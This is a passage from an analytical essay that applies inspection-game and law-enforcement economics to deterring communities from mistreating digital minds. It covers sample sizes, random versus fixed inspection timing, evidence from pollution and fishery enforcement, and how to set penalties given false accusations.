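The 106 checks in the table deter a community whose only options are to mistreat a million minds or none, but a real community can mistreat any number. *Evolutionary inspection and corruption games* models a similar choice, in which inspectees choose among increasingly profitable violations and the inspector sets a fine for each. The number of checks the keeper needs depends on how the fine changes with the size of the violation.

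Say that the community gains v per period from each mind it mistreats, or Dv in total. Start with a lump-sum penalty F, which is the same for one mistreated mind as for a billion, and assume as before that a caught community also forfeits its whole gain. Let m = 1 − n/N be the chance that a given mistreated mind stays out of the sample. The community then gets away with a violation with probability m^D. Violating does not pay if the average penalty is at least as large as the gain that the community keeps on average:

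(1 − m^D)F ≥ m^D × Dv

Dividing both sides by m^D and by D gives:

F × (m^(−D) − 1)/D ≥ v

Since m is less than 1, m^(−D) grows with D like money at compound interest. The longer money earns compound interest, the more it earns per year on average. In the same way, (m^(−D) − 1)/D rises with D, so the left side of the inequality is smallest when D is 1. The smallest violation is therefore the hardest to deter, and a sample that makes it unprofitable to mistreat one mind makes it unprofitable to mistreat any number. (The exact chance of getting away with a larger violation is slightly below m^D, which only strengthens the result.) Putting D = 1 into the inequality gives the required sample:

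n = Nv/(v + F)

This is the deterrence threshold from before, applied to a single mind, with q equal to n/N.

If F is 9,000,000v, nine times the gain from mistreating a million minds, then 112 checks per period are enough to deter a community with a billion minds from violations of any size. Deterring the million-mind violation alone takes 106 checks, but with that many, a community that mistreated 100,000 minds would run a 1.05% risk of being caught and come out ahead by about 4,000v on average.

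If the penalty is instead nine times the gain per mistreated mind, so that a community that mistreats twice as many minds pays twice as much, the keeper needs a 10% chance of detection at every scale. That takes 106 checks if the community mistreats a million minds, but 100 million if it mistreats only one, because that mind has to be in the sample 10% of the time. If the keeper made only 111 checks, the community would maximize its average profit, at about 230,000v, by mistreating about 470,000 minds, with only a 5% risk of detection. Charging only for the mistreated minds that inspectors find would not help either, because the community would lose 10v on each one with probability n/N, and n/N would still have to be a tenth.

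So a lump sum cuts the number of checks by a factor of about 900,000, but only by penalizing a community nine million times its gain for mistreating one mind. Apart from whether that is wise, the result has two limits that concern the sample. One is that 111 checks would almost never detect a small violation. If a community mistreats 100 minds, perhaps because its leaders enjoy it or cannot work out the expected penalty, the inspectors have about one chance in 90,000 of noticing in any period. The scheme protects those minds only if a tiny risk of an enormous loss deters the community, and such a risk would not deter the gambler with a limited fear of large losses.

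The result also depends on the community losing its whole gain when inspectors find a single victim. Under the IAEA plan, one bad container in the sample counts as detection, and the manual leaves open what should happen next, though it mentions inspecting everything as one option. A keeper would need some such follow-up to find out how many other minds the community mistreated and how much it had saved. But if the gain is the pleasure somebody took in cruelty, the keeper can't take it back. The penalty then deters a violation only if (1 − m^D)F is at least Dv, and now the largest violations are the hardest to deter. With 112 checks, a community that mistreated ten million minds would be caught 67% of the time and lose about 6.1 million v on average, for a pleasure worth 10 million v to it. An additional penalty equal to the gain would restore the original result, if the keeper could measure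 the gain.

### Tests that miss, and violations chosen to be missed

Inspectors will not recognise every mistreated mind they look at. Let λ now be the probability that a check on a mistreated mind reveals the mistreatment. Each mistreated mind goes unnoticed with probability 1 − λn/N, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/λ:

n = (N/λ)(1 − β^(1/D))

If checks find only half of the violations they look for, the lump-sum scheme needs 222 checks instead of 111, which is still very few, and the per-mind penalty needs 200 million instead of 100 million. If the detection rate λ is below 10%, the per-mind penalty cannot deter small violations, because the community does not have enough minds to check.

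This formula assumes that cases are missed by chance, but a community that means to cheat will pick the method that the test is worst at detecting, so λ has to be the detection rate for that method. In the general model of Avenhaus and colleagues, the gain and the penalty help determine whether the inspectee violates, but they don't affect which method it picks if all methods bring the same gain.

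Suppose there are two equally profitable ways to mistreat a mind, A and B. A check of the records finds A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while an interview with the mind finds A 10% of the time and B 60%. A keeper that used only the records check might average its two rates, take λ to be 50%, and conclude that the lump-sum scheme needs 222 checks. But the community would use B, for which λ is 10%, so the scheme would need 1,111. Using only interviews would also require 1,111 checks, because the community would switch to A. If the inspectors instead choose at random for each mind, checking the records with probability 5/13 and interviewing with probability 8/13, they find either method 41% of the time. The community then gains nothing by switching methods, and 273 checks are enough.

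A violator can also evade a crude test by keeping each violation too small for it to detect. The IAEA manual mentions tipping a container to see whether its weight is about right, which might reveal that more than half of the contents had gone. A thief who knows this takes less from each container, but then has to open more of them. In the uranium example, suppose the crude test misses any loss of up to 20%. The thief can take 4 kg from each of 375 containers instead of 20 kg from each of 75. Because five times as many containers are now missing uranium, inspectors need to measure only 96 containers carefully, in addition to using the crude test on 470. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, extend the method to a series of increasingly sensitive instruments, each used on a smaller sample than the one before.

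Inspectors of digital minds could combine an automated scan of records with a slower expert examination that detects milder mistreatment the scan misses. To have a 95% chance of detecting severe mistreatment of a million minds out of a billion, they need about 3,000 scans. If milder mistreatment saves a fifth as much per mind, a community must mistreat five million minds for the same saving, and 600 expert examinations are enough. This calculation assumes that the violator treats all its victims equally badly, which may be too simple. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tested the equivalent nuclear assumption, that a thief takes the same amount from every container, and found that the effectiveness of measurements for partial losses was considerably more complicated than the standard model implies. The calculation also depends on milder mistreatment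 being less profitable. If a community can save nearly as much per mind by a method the scan misses, it needs few additional victims, and inspectors need almost as many expert examinations as scans.

The more minds an inspector checks, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a single check wrongly reports mistreatment 5% of the time, 111 checks on a community that treats all its minds well will produce at least one false report 99.7% of the time. If one report were enough to convict, nearly every community would be punished however it treated its minds, so the penalty would deter almost no one. To keep an innocent community's risk of a false report below 1% per period, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be under about one in 11,000. No test for suffering in a program is likely to be that accurate soon. A keeper should treat a first alarm as grounds for a more thorough investigation,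 and impose the penalty only if that investigation confirms mistreatment.

### The machines that are not on the list

A community can't lower its chance of being caught by spreading mistreatment across several data centres if inspectors draw the same fraction of minds in each. With D₁ mistreated minds in one centre and D₂ in another, the chance that both samples miss is m^D₁ × m^D₂, which equals m^D, where D is the total. The IAEA manual proves a more general version, in which the containers in different parts of a plant hold different amounts. In its example, inspectors sample seven groups of containers, aiming for at most a 5% chance of missing a theft of 1,500 kg. For three ways of spreading the theft over the groups, the chance of detecting none of it is between 4.3% and 4.9%, even though inspectors would often miss the part stolen from any one group.

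Spreading the abuse over listed machines therefore isn't a concern, but moving it to unlisted ones is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI systems. Inspectors have to verify both that the declared uses of computing power obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A party that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is the chance on that route.

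Suppose a community faces a penalty of nine times its gain from mistreatment, so that deterring it requires a 10% chance of detection. Suppose also that inspectors would catch mistreatment 95% of the time on listed machines and 4% of the time on unlisted ones. The community can expect to profit by using unlisted machines, and checking more of the listed ones will not deter it. The keeper should instead move money from sampling to the search for hidden machines until the chance of detection is above 10% on both listed and unlisted machines.

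Baker and colleagues note an exception to the weakest-route rule, because small violations on several routes can add up. Random sampling deals with this among declared machines, since even one mistreated mind has some chance of being in the sample. But searches for hidden data centres may miss any below a certain size, so a community could stay under that size while also breaking the rules a little on its declared machines.

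A few years earlier, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed inspecting random computer chips to enforce rules on the training of large AI models. At random moments, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint. Shavit's sampling formula is essentially the same as the one for minds, except that it replaces the share of mistreated minds with the share of chips that took part in a forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a fingerprint in time.

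To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, anywhere among ten million chips, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, that would take 232 inspectors, which looks manageable given that the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The scheme needs so few checks because a large training run has to use a lot of chips. Smaller runs need many more checks. With chips a third as fast, Shavit gives about 77,000 checks a year for a run of 10^25 operations, but 2.4 million for one the size of GPT-3's, which used about a thirtieth of the computation. Mistreating a digital mind doesn't require a lot of hardware, unless the mind itself needs it to run.

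Shavit also saw that a random draw of chips is worthless if owners can acquire chips in secret, and proposed tracking every advanced chip from the factory. This is feasible for new chips because only a few companies make them, but many older chips were already in unknown hands. Later work treats chip inspection as one safeguard among several. Baker and colleagues describe six, including devices that monitor chips from outside, interviews with staff, and programmes for whistleblowers. They expect that determined states could get round the technical safeguards until much more research is done.

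Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which parts of such a system fail first as violations need less computing power. They conclude that the search for hidden facilities becomes hopeless while inspectors could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, because small hidden facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Citing figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, they report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the company that owned them, and that hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that existing proposals give more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones.

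How bad this is for digital minds depends on how much hardware a mind needs, which nobody knows. If ten thousand minds fit in an ordinary office, neither satellites nor electricity bills will reveal them, and the keeper will have to rely mostly on people who know about the office and are willing to talk. Baker and colleagues point out that whether anyone talks depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and a small operation needs few. But a lump-sum penalty makes even unreliable informers useful. With F at 9,000,000v, a 1% chance per period that somebody reports a hidden data centre is enough to deter a community from mistreating up to about 91,000 minds there, and a 0.1% chance is enough for up to about 9,000.

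## Choosing when to inspect

So far, an inspection rate of 10% has meant a 10% chance of a visit in every period, regardless of what happened in earlier periods. A keeper that has to plan its staffing might prefer to give each community a fixed number of visits a year, on random dates. But a community can count its visits, and after the last one it knows it won't be inspected again until the next year.

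### A fixed number of visits

Dresher studied this situation in a test-ban memorandum, and von Stengel solved a more general version. Suppose T periods and K visits remain, and the community wants to violate the welfare floor once. The community gains 1 if the inspectors stay away in the period when it violates and loses b if they come, where b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. Inspectors detect a violation if and only if they visit while it is happening.

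In each period the keeper sets the probability of a visit, p, so that the community does equally well by violating now and by waiting. Violating now brings in 1 − p(1 + b) on average. The value of waiting depends on the same game with one period fewer, so von Stengel builds up the solution from the last period. The result is:

p = s(T − 1, K − 1) / s(T, K)

Here s(T, K) is the sum of C(T, i) × b^(K − i) over all i from 0 to K, and C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of T. The community's expected gain is C(T − 1, K) / s(T, K).

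With ten months, two visits and a penalty of nine times the gain from an uncaught violation, s(10, 2) is 81 + 90 + 45 = 216, and s(9, 1) is 9 + 9 = 18. The probability of a visit in the first month is 18/216, or 8.3%, and the community's expected gain is 36/216, or one sixth, of the gain from an uncaught violation.

Two visits in ten months is a rate of 20%, twice the deterrence threshold for this penalty, yet the community still comes out ahead by waiting. Von Stengel shows that if the keeper commits to this plan in advance, the community complies as long as any visits remain and violates once they have run out. In this example, they run out with at least a month left one time in six. To keep that from happening more often, the keeper has to save its visits for late in the period. The formula gives a 1/12 chance of a visit in each of the first eight months, 1/2 in the ninth and 5/6 in the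 tenth.

More visits reduce the community's expected gain, but nothing short of a visit in every period removes it:

| Visits in ten months | Chance of a visit in the first month | Community's expected gain, as a share of an uncaught violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 47% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 17% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 0.7% |

A community does better still if it violates as often as it can and keeps its gains from before it is caught. With two visits, it expects 120/216, or 56%, of a month's gain. Von Stengel proves that the keeper's best schedule is the same for this community as for one that means to violate only once, so the keeper doesn't need to know how many violations it has missed. This is true only if the penalty is the same multiple of the gain for every violation.

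### A fresh draw every period

The alternative is to ignore past visits. Each month the keeper holds an independent draw that gives the community a 10% chance of a visit. If the penalty is nine times the gain, 10% is the deterrence threshold, so a violation gains nothing on average in any month. Keeping track of past visits no longer helps the community, provided it believes the draw is genuine.

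This takes one visit on average over ten months. A fixed quota of one visit in that time would leave the community 47% of its gain.

The disadvantage is an uneven workload. In ten months, a given community has a 35% chance of no visits and a 7% chance of three or more. This variation mostly evens out across many communities. A keeper responsible for 100 communities would make ten visits in an average month, but would need enough inspectors for 17 visits to cover 99% of months. With 10,000 communities, it would average 1,000 visits a month and need capacity for about 1,070.

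A keeper with a fixed staff can also draw exactly ten communities every month from the full 100. Each community then has a 10% chance of inspection every month regardless of its history, and the workload never changes. But if the ten visits are spread over the month and news of them gets around, the other 90 communities know after the tenth visit that they are safe for the rest of the month. The keeper should therefore start all ten visits at the same time or use shorter periods.

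Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomization device, instead of a fixed number of visits. A computer can also search for a timetable that looks random but suits the available staff. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) gives an example in which five inspectors must visit each site once every five days on average. The program rejects any plan in which the gaps between visits to a site fail a statistical test for an exponential distribution, which arises when the chance of a visit is the same at every moment. The aim is a "memoryless" plan, in which past visits don't help anyone predict the next one. However, this kind of test checks only the lengths of the gaps, not their order. A plan in which every short gap came before a long one could pass, and a community that noticed the pattern could exploit it.

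### Minds that run fast

Inspectors can catch only what is happening during a visit, unless there are records of what happened before. If a mind runs a thousand times as fast as a human, an operator could start it in the evening, mistreat it for what may feel to it like a year, and delete it by morning.

Let inspectors come at random moments, at an average rate of ρ visits per unit of time, and let a violation last for a time τ. Cut τ into n short slices. The chance of a visit in any one slice is about ρτ/n, so the chance that no visit falls in any of them is (1 − ρτ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−ρτ) as the slices get shorter. The chance of catching the violation in progress is therefore:

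1 − e^(−ρτ)

At human speed, monthly visits are almost certain to interrupt a violation that lasts a year. At a thousand times human speed, they almost never are:

| Length of the violation for the mind | Length in real time | Chance of catching it with one visit a month on average | Average gap between visits for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 8.8 hours | 1.2% | 3.5 days |
| A month | 44 minutes | 0.1% | 6.9 hours |
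| A day | 86 seconds | 0.003% | 14 minutes |

Short violations are less likely to be caught, but they also tend to be less profitable, which partly makes up for this. Suppose a community gains v per hour from a violation, but forfeits that gain and pays a lump sum F if inspectors catch it. The same algebra as for the number of mistreated minds shows that the shortest violations are the hardest to deter, and that visits at an average rate of v/F per hour deter violations of any length. If a community saves $1 million a month and faces a $20 million penalty, one surprise visit every 20 months on average is enough to deter it.

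If the saving depends only on how long the machines run, the speed of the minds does not affect this result. If the saving is proportional to the work the minds do, running them a thousand times as fast multiplies v by a thousand. With the same penalty, inspectors would then have to come every 14.6 hours.

No inspectorate could keep that up, but a device attached to the hardware could. Much as chips save fingerprints in Shavit's proposal, it could save a short stretch of whatever the machine is running at random moments. If it does this at rate ρ, and inspectors visit during the period with probability q and read everything it has saved, the chance of catching a violation is:

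q(1 − e^(−ρτ))

Suppose deterrence requires a 10% chance of being caught, and inspectors visit 20% of the time. The records then have to show half of all violations. This takes one record every 12.6 hours on average for a violation that lasts a year for the mind, and about one every two minutes for a violation that lasts a day. The number of visits needed doesn't depend on how fast the mind runs. Inspectors still have to visit at least 10% of the time, however complete the records are, because a violation is only discovered if someone reads them.

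Random records also expose less of a community's private business than a complete log would, especially if they stay sealed until an inspector opens them. But the operator must not be able to delete them or tell when the next one is due. One second of warning is nearly 17 minutes to a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human, and a program could swap in a contented mind in much less than a second. A single record may also show too little to prove mistreatment, so the detection rate λ may be low even if the device works perfectly.

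Faster detection also shortens a victim's wait if deterrence fails. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study an inspector who announces a test procedure in advance, applies it repeatedly and sometimes raises false alarms. If neither side cares when an alarm comes, only the overall probabilities of a missed violation and a false alarm matter, and the inspector may as well wait until the end to decide. If the inspector prefers early detection and the violator prefers late detection, the inspector should instead judge the procedure by the average time until a violation is detected and the average time until a false alarm.

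Delays in detection matter to a mistreated mind. If inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting each month, find 60% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant communities, they take an average of 16.7 months to catch a community that violates continuously and 200 months to accuse an innocent one. For a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human, 16.7 months amounts to almost 1,400 years. A keeper concerned about this delay may want software to screen the records as they arrive, even though this gives up some of the privacy that sealed records offer.

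### When the date can be public

If records cover everything since the last visit, keeping the date of the next one secret matters less. A community that knows inspectors will come on 1 January and read the whole year's records gains nothing by behaving well only in December. A fixed date also lets the community prepare its staff and files, and lets the keeper plan its work.

Random dates still deter better than fixed ones when a violator may be gone before the inspectors arrive. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of losing office each month and does not care what happens afterwards. If he starts violating just after an annual visit, he has a 28% chance of still being in office for the next one. If the keeper instead has a one in twelve chance of visiting each month, the average wait is also 12 months, but the chance that inspectors come while he is in office is 43%, because the possibility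 of an early visit raises his risk more than the possibility of a late one lowers it.

Fixed inspection dates can be better than random ones if cheating prolongs an arrangement. An entrepreneur who spends an investor's money on himself delays the breakthrough that would end the funding, so he can expect to still be funded when the auditor comes. Random timing then makes the investor pay for some early audits that add little deterrence, and fixed dates are cheaper. Mistreating digital minds seems more likely to cut an arrangement short, through a leak or a scandal, which favours random dates.

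The best timing also depends on the purpose of the inspection. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches at random between high and low, but is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort, which the regulator can't see. The firm profits from its reputation, and each inspection makes its current quality public. If the regulator only wants to motivate the firm, the cheapest policy is to make an inspection equally likely at every moment. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because there is little new to learn just after an inspection.

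A regulator that wants both should combine them. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length with no visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms and moves the others to a pool from which it picks at random.

A keeper also wants both, since neighbouring communities need evidence that the floor is being met. In the model, the holiday is safe because quality persists, so neglect during the holiday may still show at the next inspection. But the treatment of a digital mind can change in an instant. Without records, a community could go below the floor the day after a visit and return to it the day before the holiday ended. With records that the community cannot destroy, a short holiday makes sense, because inspectors who returned within a week would mostly reread the same records.

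A shortage of inspectors is another reason to make inspections predictable. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares students who learn only what an exam covers with drivers who slow down only where they expect police. In his model, announcing what will be checked works better when monitoring is very costly, and keeping people guessing works better otherwise. Suppose deterrence takes a 10% inspection rate but the keeper has enough inspectors for only 5%. Visits spread over the whole year would deter nobody. If the keeper announced that all visits would fall in six particular months, the rate in those months would be 10%, and communities would comply for half the year.

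Announcing which months will be inspected would do little for digital minds, because an operator could pause the work in those months and catch up in the others. Announcing which rules inspectors will check may be more useful. A keeper that cannot enforce the whole floor could name the worst forms of mistreatment and look only for those. Communities would then feel free to break the other rules, so this policy suits a keeper that would otherwise fail to enforce any rules.

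### What happened when inspectors were predictable

The best evidence on predictable timing comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Many official monitors measure particles only every sixth day, because daily measurement roughly doubles the annual cost per site (from about $21,000 to $41,000, by a 1993 estimate). The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

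The satellite detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap was over 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and there was no gap when it had been far below. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. In 490 cases where a six-day site closed, the gap averaged 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

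These comparisons make it hard to attribute the difference to the weather or some other cycle. Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without moving the pollution to other days. Local governments may have helped them. Cities can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The federal agency holds counties responsible for air quality, so local governments had their own reason to want clean air on monitored days. A community's government would be in the same position if the keeper fined the whole community for what one operator did.

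The 1.6% gap may be small partly because a factory cannot easily stop polluting for one day in six. With a few commands, an operator could replace a mistreated mind with a contented one for a day, so the gap could be larger for digital minds.

Measuring more often seems to have helped in the American case. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou says some of these sites showed signs of gaming when they were far from a daily monitor. More frequent inspections had the opposite effect in central Chile. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) describes a randomized trial conducted there with the national fisheries service. Chilean law bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. The trial randomly varied how often and how predictably government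 inspectors visited street markets, and researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake.

Visits on a predictable schedule did not work because vendors hid the hake and sold it on request, or kept it on ice and claimed it had been caught legally in August. Unpredictable, less frequent visits greatly reduced the amount of hake for sale, even counting the hidden and frozen fish. More frequent visits backfired because, according to Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, vendors learned the inspectors' routines sooner and cheated more effectively.

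The difference between the two countries may be due to how hard evasion is. Cutting emissions every third day is probably almost as much trouble as cutting them all the time, whereas a vendor can hide fish under the counter however often inspectors come. Hiding mistreatment of digital minds is probably more like hiding fish. The Chilean result also shows a limit of the threshold formula, which treats the inspection rate q and the detection rate λ as independent. If a community learns from each visit how inspectors search, raising q lowers λ, and the product λq may even fall. Random dates don't prevent this learning, so inspectors should also vary what they examine.

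The evidence from hospitals is less clear. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital before and after a scheduled inspection. Performance rose beforehand and dropped immediately afterwards, though some of the improvement remained. Of the quality measures studied, 48% had a significantly worse trend after the inspection and 4% a better one. This suggests that surprise visits would help, but the study covers only one hospital, and many of the measures were already too high before the inspection to improve much.

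Danish inspectors were no better at finding quality problems in hospitals on unannounced visits than on announced ones, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. This result does not show whether hospitals behave better between visits if they never know when the next one will be. Announced visits may also have worked as well because the problems inspectors look for in hospitals, such as poor training, take too long to fix beforehand.

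The keeper can check some parts of a welfare floor on a fixed date, because violations of them can't be undone before the inspectors arrive. For example, a community that erased the states of its minds when it was supposed to store them can't restore them, even with a month's notice. But if an operator can change something at once, even a short warning gives it time to hide mistreatment. Australia now requires short-notice inspections of its hospitals, typically with 48 hours' notice, which is equivalent to about five and a half years for a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human.

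## Setting the penalty

Most calculations so far have taken the penalty as given, usually at nine times the gain. A keeper that can choose the penalty can raise it and inspect less often. Becker (1974) made the classic case for this in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. An offender who cares only about average results responds to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If the state halves the chance and doubles the punishment, the amount of crime stays the same, but police and courts cost less. The state can repeat this exchange indefinitely, so the cheapest policy is an enormous punishment imposed very rarely.

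The exchange between penalty and inspections is only roughly one for one, because a caught community also forfeits its gain. With g = 1, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.05, as in earlier examples, inspectors must visit 180 of every 1,000 communities per period if the penalty is 9. They must visit 18 if it is 99, and fewer than two if it is 999.

Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals so harshly while catching few of them. But he also gave reasons for setting penalties below the maximum, including that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. English law allowed the death penalty for less serious crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out.

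A reluctant tribunal has the same effect as a poor test. Suppose there are no false alarms, and that raising the penalty from 49 to 99 makes the tribunal so cautious that λ effectively falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The keeper then has to inspect 3.3% of the time under either penalty.

### Communities with little to lose

A penalty cannot take more from a community than it has. In their survey of the economics of enforcement, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) treat the offender's wealth as the upper limit on any fine. If the harm exceeds that wealth, even a fine that takes all of it deters too few people.

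The limit matters most when the keeper cannot take back the gain. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness and enjoys eating it. A community likewise keeps the pleasure of cruelty even when inspectors catch it, so the average penalty λqf has to be at least g to deter it from cruelty. Suppose a community has 50 to lose and inspectors find 60% of violations. Even if they come every period, the average penalty is at most 30, so a community that values a period of cruelty at more than 30 will not stop. Perfect inspectors would raise the limit to 50, but no threat can deter a community that values cruelty more than everything it could lose.

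The keeper can still stop such a community by taking away its means of violating the floor, which would mean removing the victims and the hardware. Becker makes a similar point about prison, which prevents crimes while the offender is inside, even if it deters nobody. Removal works only after inspectors have found the abuse, so the inspection rate for these communities determines how long the abuse lasts.

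If anyone can found a community, someone who wants to mistreat digital minds could deliberately found one that has little to lose, with rented computers and no savings. The keeper could prevent this by requiring a deposit before a community runs any digital minds.

Another way to work within the limit is to punish a dangerous act instead of the harm it may cause. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The state can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or fine anyone who uses such a tank $1 million. The two fines deter equally well if owners can pay them, but more owners can pay $1 million.

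For digital minds, the equivalent of a bad tank might be a switched-off recording device. Suppose mistreatment brings a gain of 1, the community has 10 to lose, and inspectors visit 20% of the time. If they recognise mistreatment on only 10% of visits, deterring it requires a penalty of 49, which is more than the community has to lose. But if nobody can secretly mistreat minds without switching off the recorder, and inspectors notice a switched-off recorder 95% of the time, a penalty of 4.3 for switching it off is enough.

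### Leaving a reason to stop

A community that the penalty fails to deter still decides how badly to treat its digital minds. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one marginal deterrence. This incentive requires the expected penalty to rise with the gain from the offence, so a keeper that imposes the maximum penalty for every violation removes it.

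Suppose inspectors catch mild and severe mistreatment equally often, 6% of the time, and that no community has more than 50 to lose. An ordinary community gains 1 from mild mistreatment and 3 from severe mistreatment. A desperate one gains 5 and 7. Their average results depend on the penalties:

| | 50 for any mistreatment | 16 for mild, 50 for severe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary community, mild mistreatment | −2.06 | −0.02 |
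| Ordinary community, severe mistreatment | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Desperate community, mild mistreatment | 1.70 | 3.74 |
| Desperate community, severe mistreatment | 3.58 | 3.58 |

Both schedules deter the ordinary community but not the desperate one, which does best with severe mistreatment under the flat penalty and with mild mistreatment under the graduated one.

The graduated schedule is a weaker deterrent to mild mistreatment. The flat penalty deters communities that would gain up to 3.2 from it, whereas a penalty of 16 deters only those that would gain up to 1.02. Whether the graduated schedule is still worthwhile depends on how many communities would gain between 1.02 and 3.2, how many cannot be deterred, and how much worse severe mistreatment is. A keeper that expects a few very cruel communities should probably accept some extra mild violations to restrain them.

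Marginal deterrence can also come from a greater chance of being caught and convicted for worse crimes. Stigler notes that the state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, and Becker found that American courts in 1960 both convicted more often and imposed longer sentences for more serious felonies. With random sampling, inspectors are automatically more likely to come across a victim when there are more victims. But sampling does not by itself discourage a community from treating the same number of minds more cruelly.

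Penalties should give a community that has already mistreated minds a reason to stop. If mistreatment already carries the maximum penalty, a community that expects an inspection loses nothing more by erasing its victims first. The keeper should therefore reserve part of the penalty for destroying minds or records. It could also reduce the penalty for a community that stops, reports itself and hands over the victims. The reduction should be smaller once an inspection has begun. Otherwise a community could mistreat its minds until inspectors arrived and then confess for the same reduction.

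### How much the innocent should risk

A maximal penalty is most troubling when inspectors make mistakes. In their September 2026 paper, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti subtract the harm of false accusations from the benefits of auditing. Total welfare and the firm's accuracy are then both highest at the lowest audit rate that stops people from faking. This holds only if stopping all faking is worth the false accusations it takes; otherwise, it would be better not to audit at all.

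That determines how much deterrence to aim for, but many combinations of audit rate and penalty achieve it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that ignores the harm to innocent applicants prefers the largest penalty allowed and the fewest audits. A planner who counts this harm prefers milder penalties and more detection, provided the harm to a wrongly accused applicant grows faster than the penalty. In their main example, the harm grows with the square of what an applicant loses by being caught. With the values from one of their simulations, the planner's formula gives a loss of 4.8 and a detection rate of 18%. A firm allowed to impose a loss of up to 8 would choose 8 and a detection rate of 11%. The planner's ideal penalty does not depend on how much applicants gain by faking, so the planner should respond to more profitable faking with more audits.

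Polinsky and Shavell, by contrast, find that if people are neutral about risk, the maximum fine remains best even when courts make mistakes. The two results differ because they are based on different assumptions about the loss from a false accusation. If 1,000 communities all comply, with the same λ and α as before, then under a penalty of 9 inspectors falsely accuse about nine of them per period, who lose 81 in total. A penalty of 99 requires so few inspections that there is less than one false accusation per period on average, for an average total loss of about 90.

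If a loss of 99 is eleven times as bad as a loss of 9, the innocent are only slightly worse off under the harsher penalty, and the keeper needs only a tenth as many visits. If the harm instead grows with the square of the loss, false accusations do about twelve times as much total harm under the harsher penalty. Polinsky and Shavell say that the best fine is usually below the maximum when people dislike risk. False convictions can lower the best fine much further, because people who obey a law often far outnumber those who break it.

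For penalties that approach a community's whole stake, it seems better to assume that harm grows faster than the penalty. A community with a stake of 100 can probably absorb a loss of 9 by postponing some projects, but a loss of 99 would destroy it, and the digital minds in its care would need somewhere else to go.

False alarms also change how honest communities behave. Polinsky and Shavell describe people who take more care than the law requires because a court might measure their care wrongly. Communities might likewise treat their minds a little better than the floor requires, which would be welcome. But if a test responds to something irrelevant, they will provide more of that instead. Other communities may decide that running digital minds is not worth the risk, possibly including those that would have treated them best.

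### Requiring a second positive test

The keeper can reduce false accusations without giving up deterrence by penalizing only communities that fail two tests. Inspectors need to run the second test only on communities that fail the first. If the tests' errors are independent, a community that committed a violation fails both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and an innocent community fails both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

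Confirmation makes violators harder to convict, so inspectors have to visit more often. With g = 1 and f = 9, the threshold becomes:

1 / (0.36 + (0.36 − 0.0025) × 9) = 28.0%

For 1,000 communities that all comply, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for imposing the penalty | Inspection rate needed | Tests per period | False accusations per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 18.0% | 180 | 9.0 |
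| Two tests, either positive | 13.3% | 259 | 13.0 |
| Two tests, both positive | 28.0% | 294 | 0.7 |
| Three tests, all positive | 46.3% | 488 | 0.06 |

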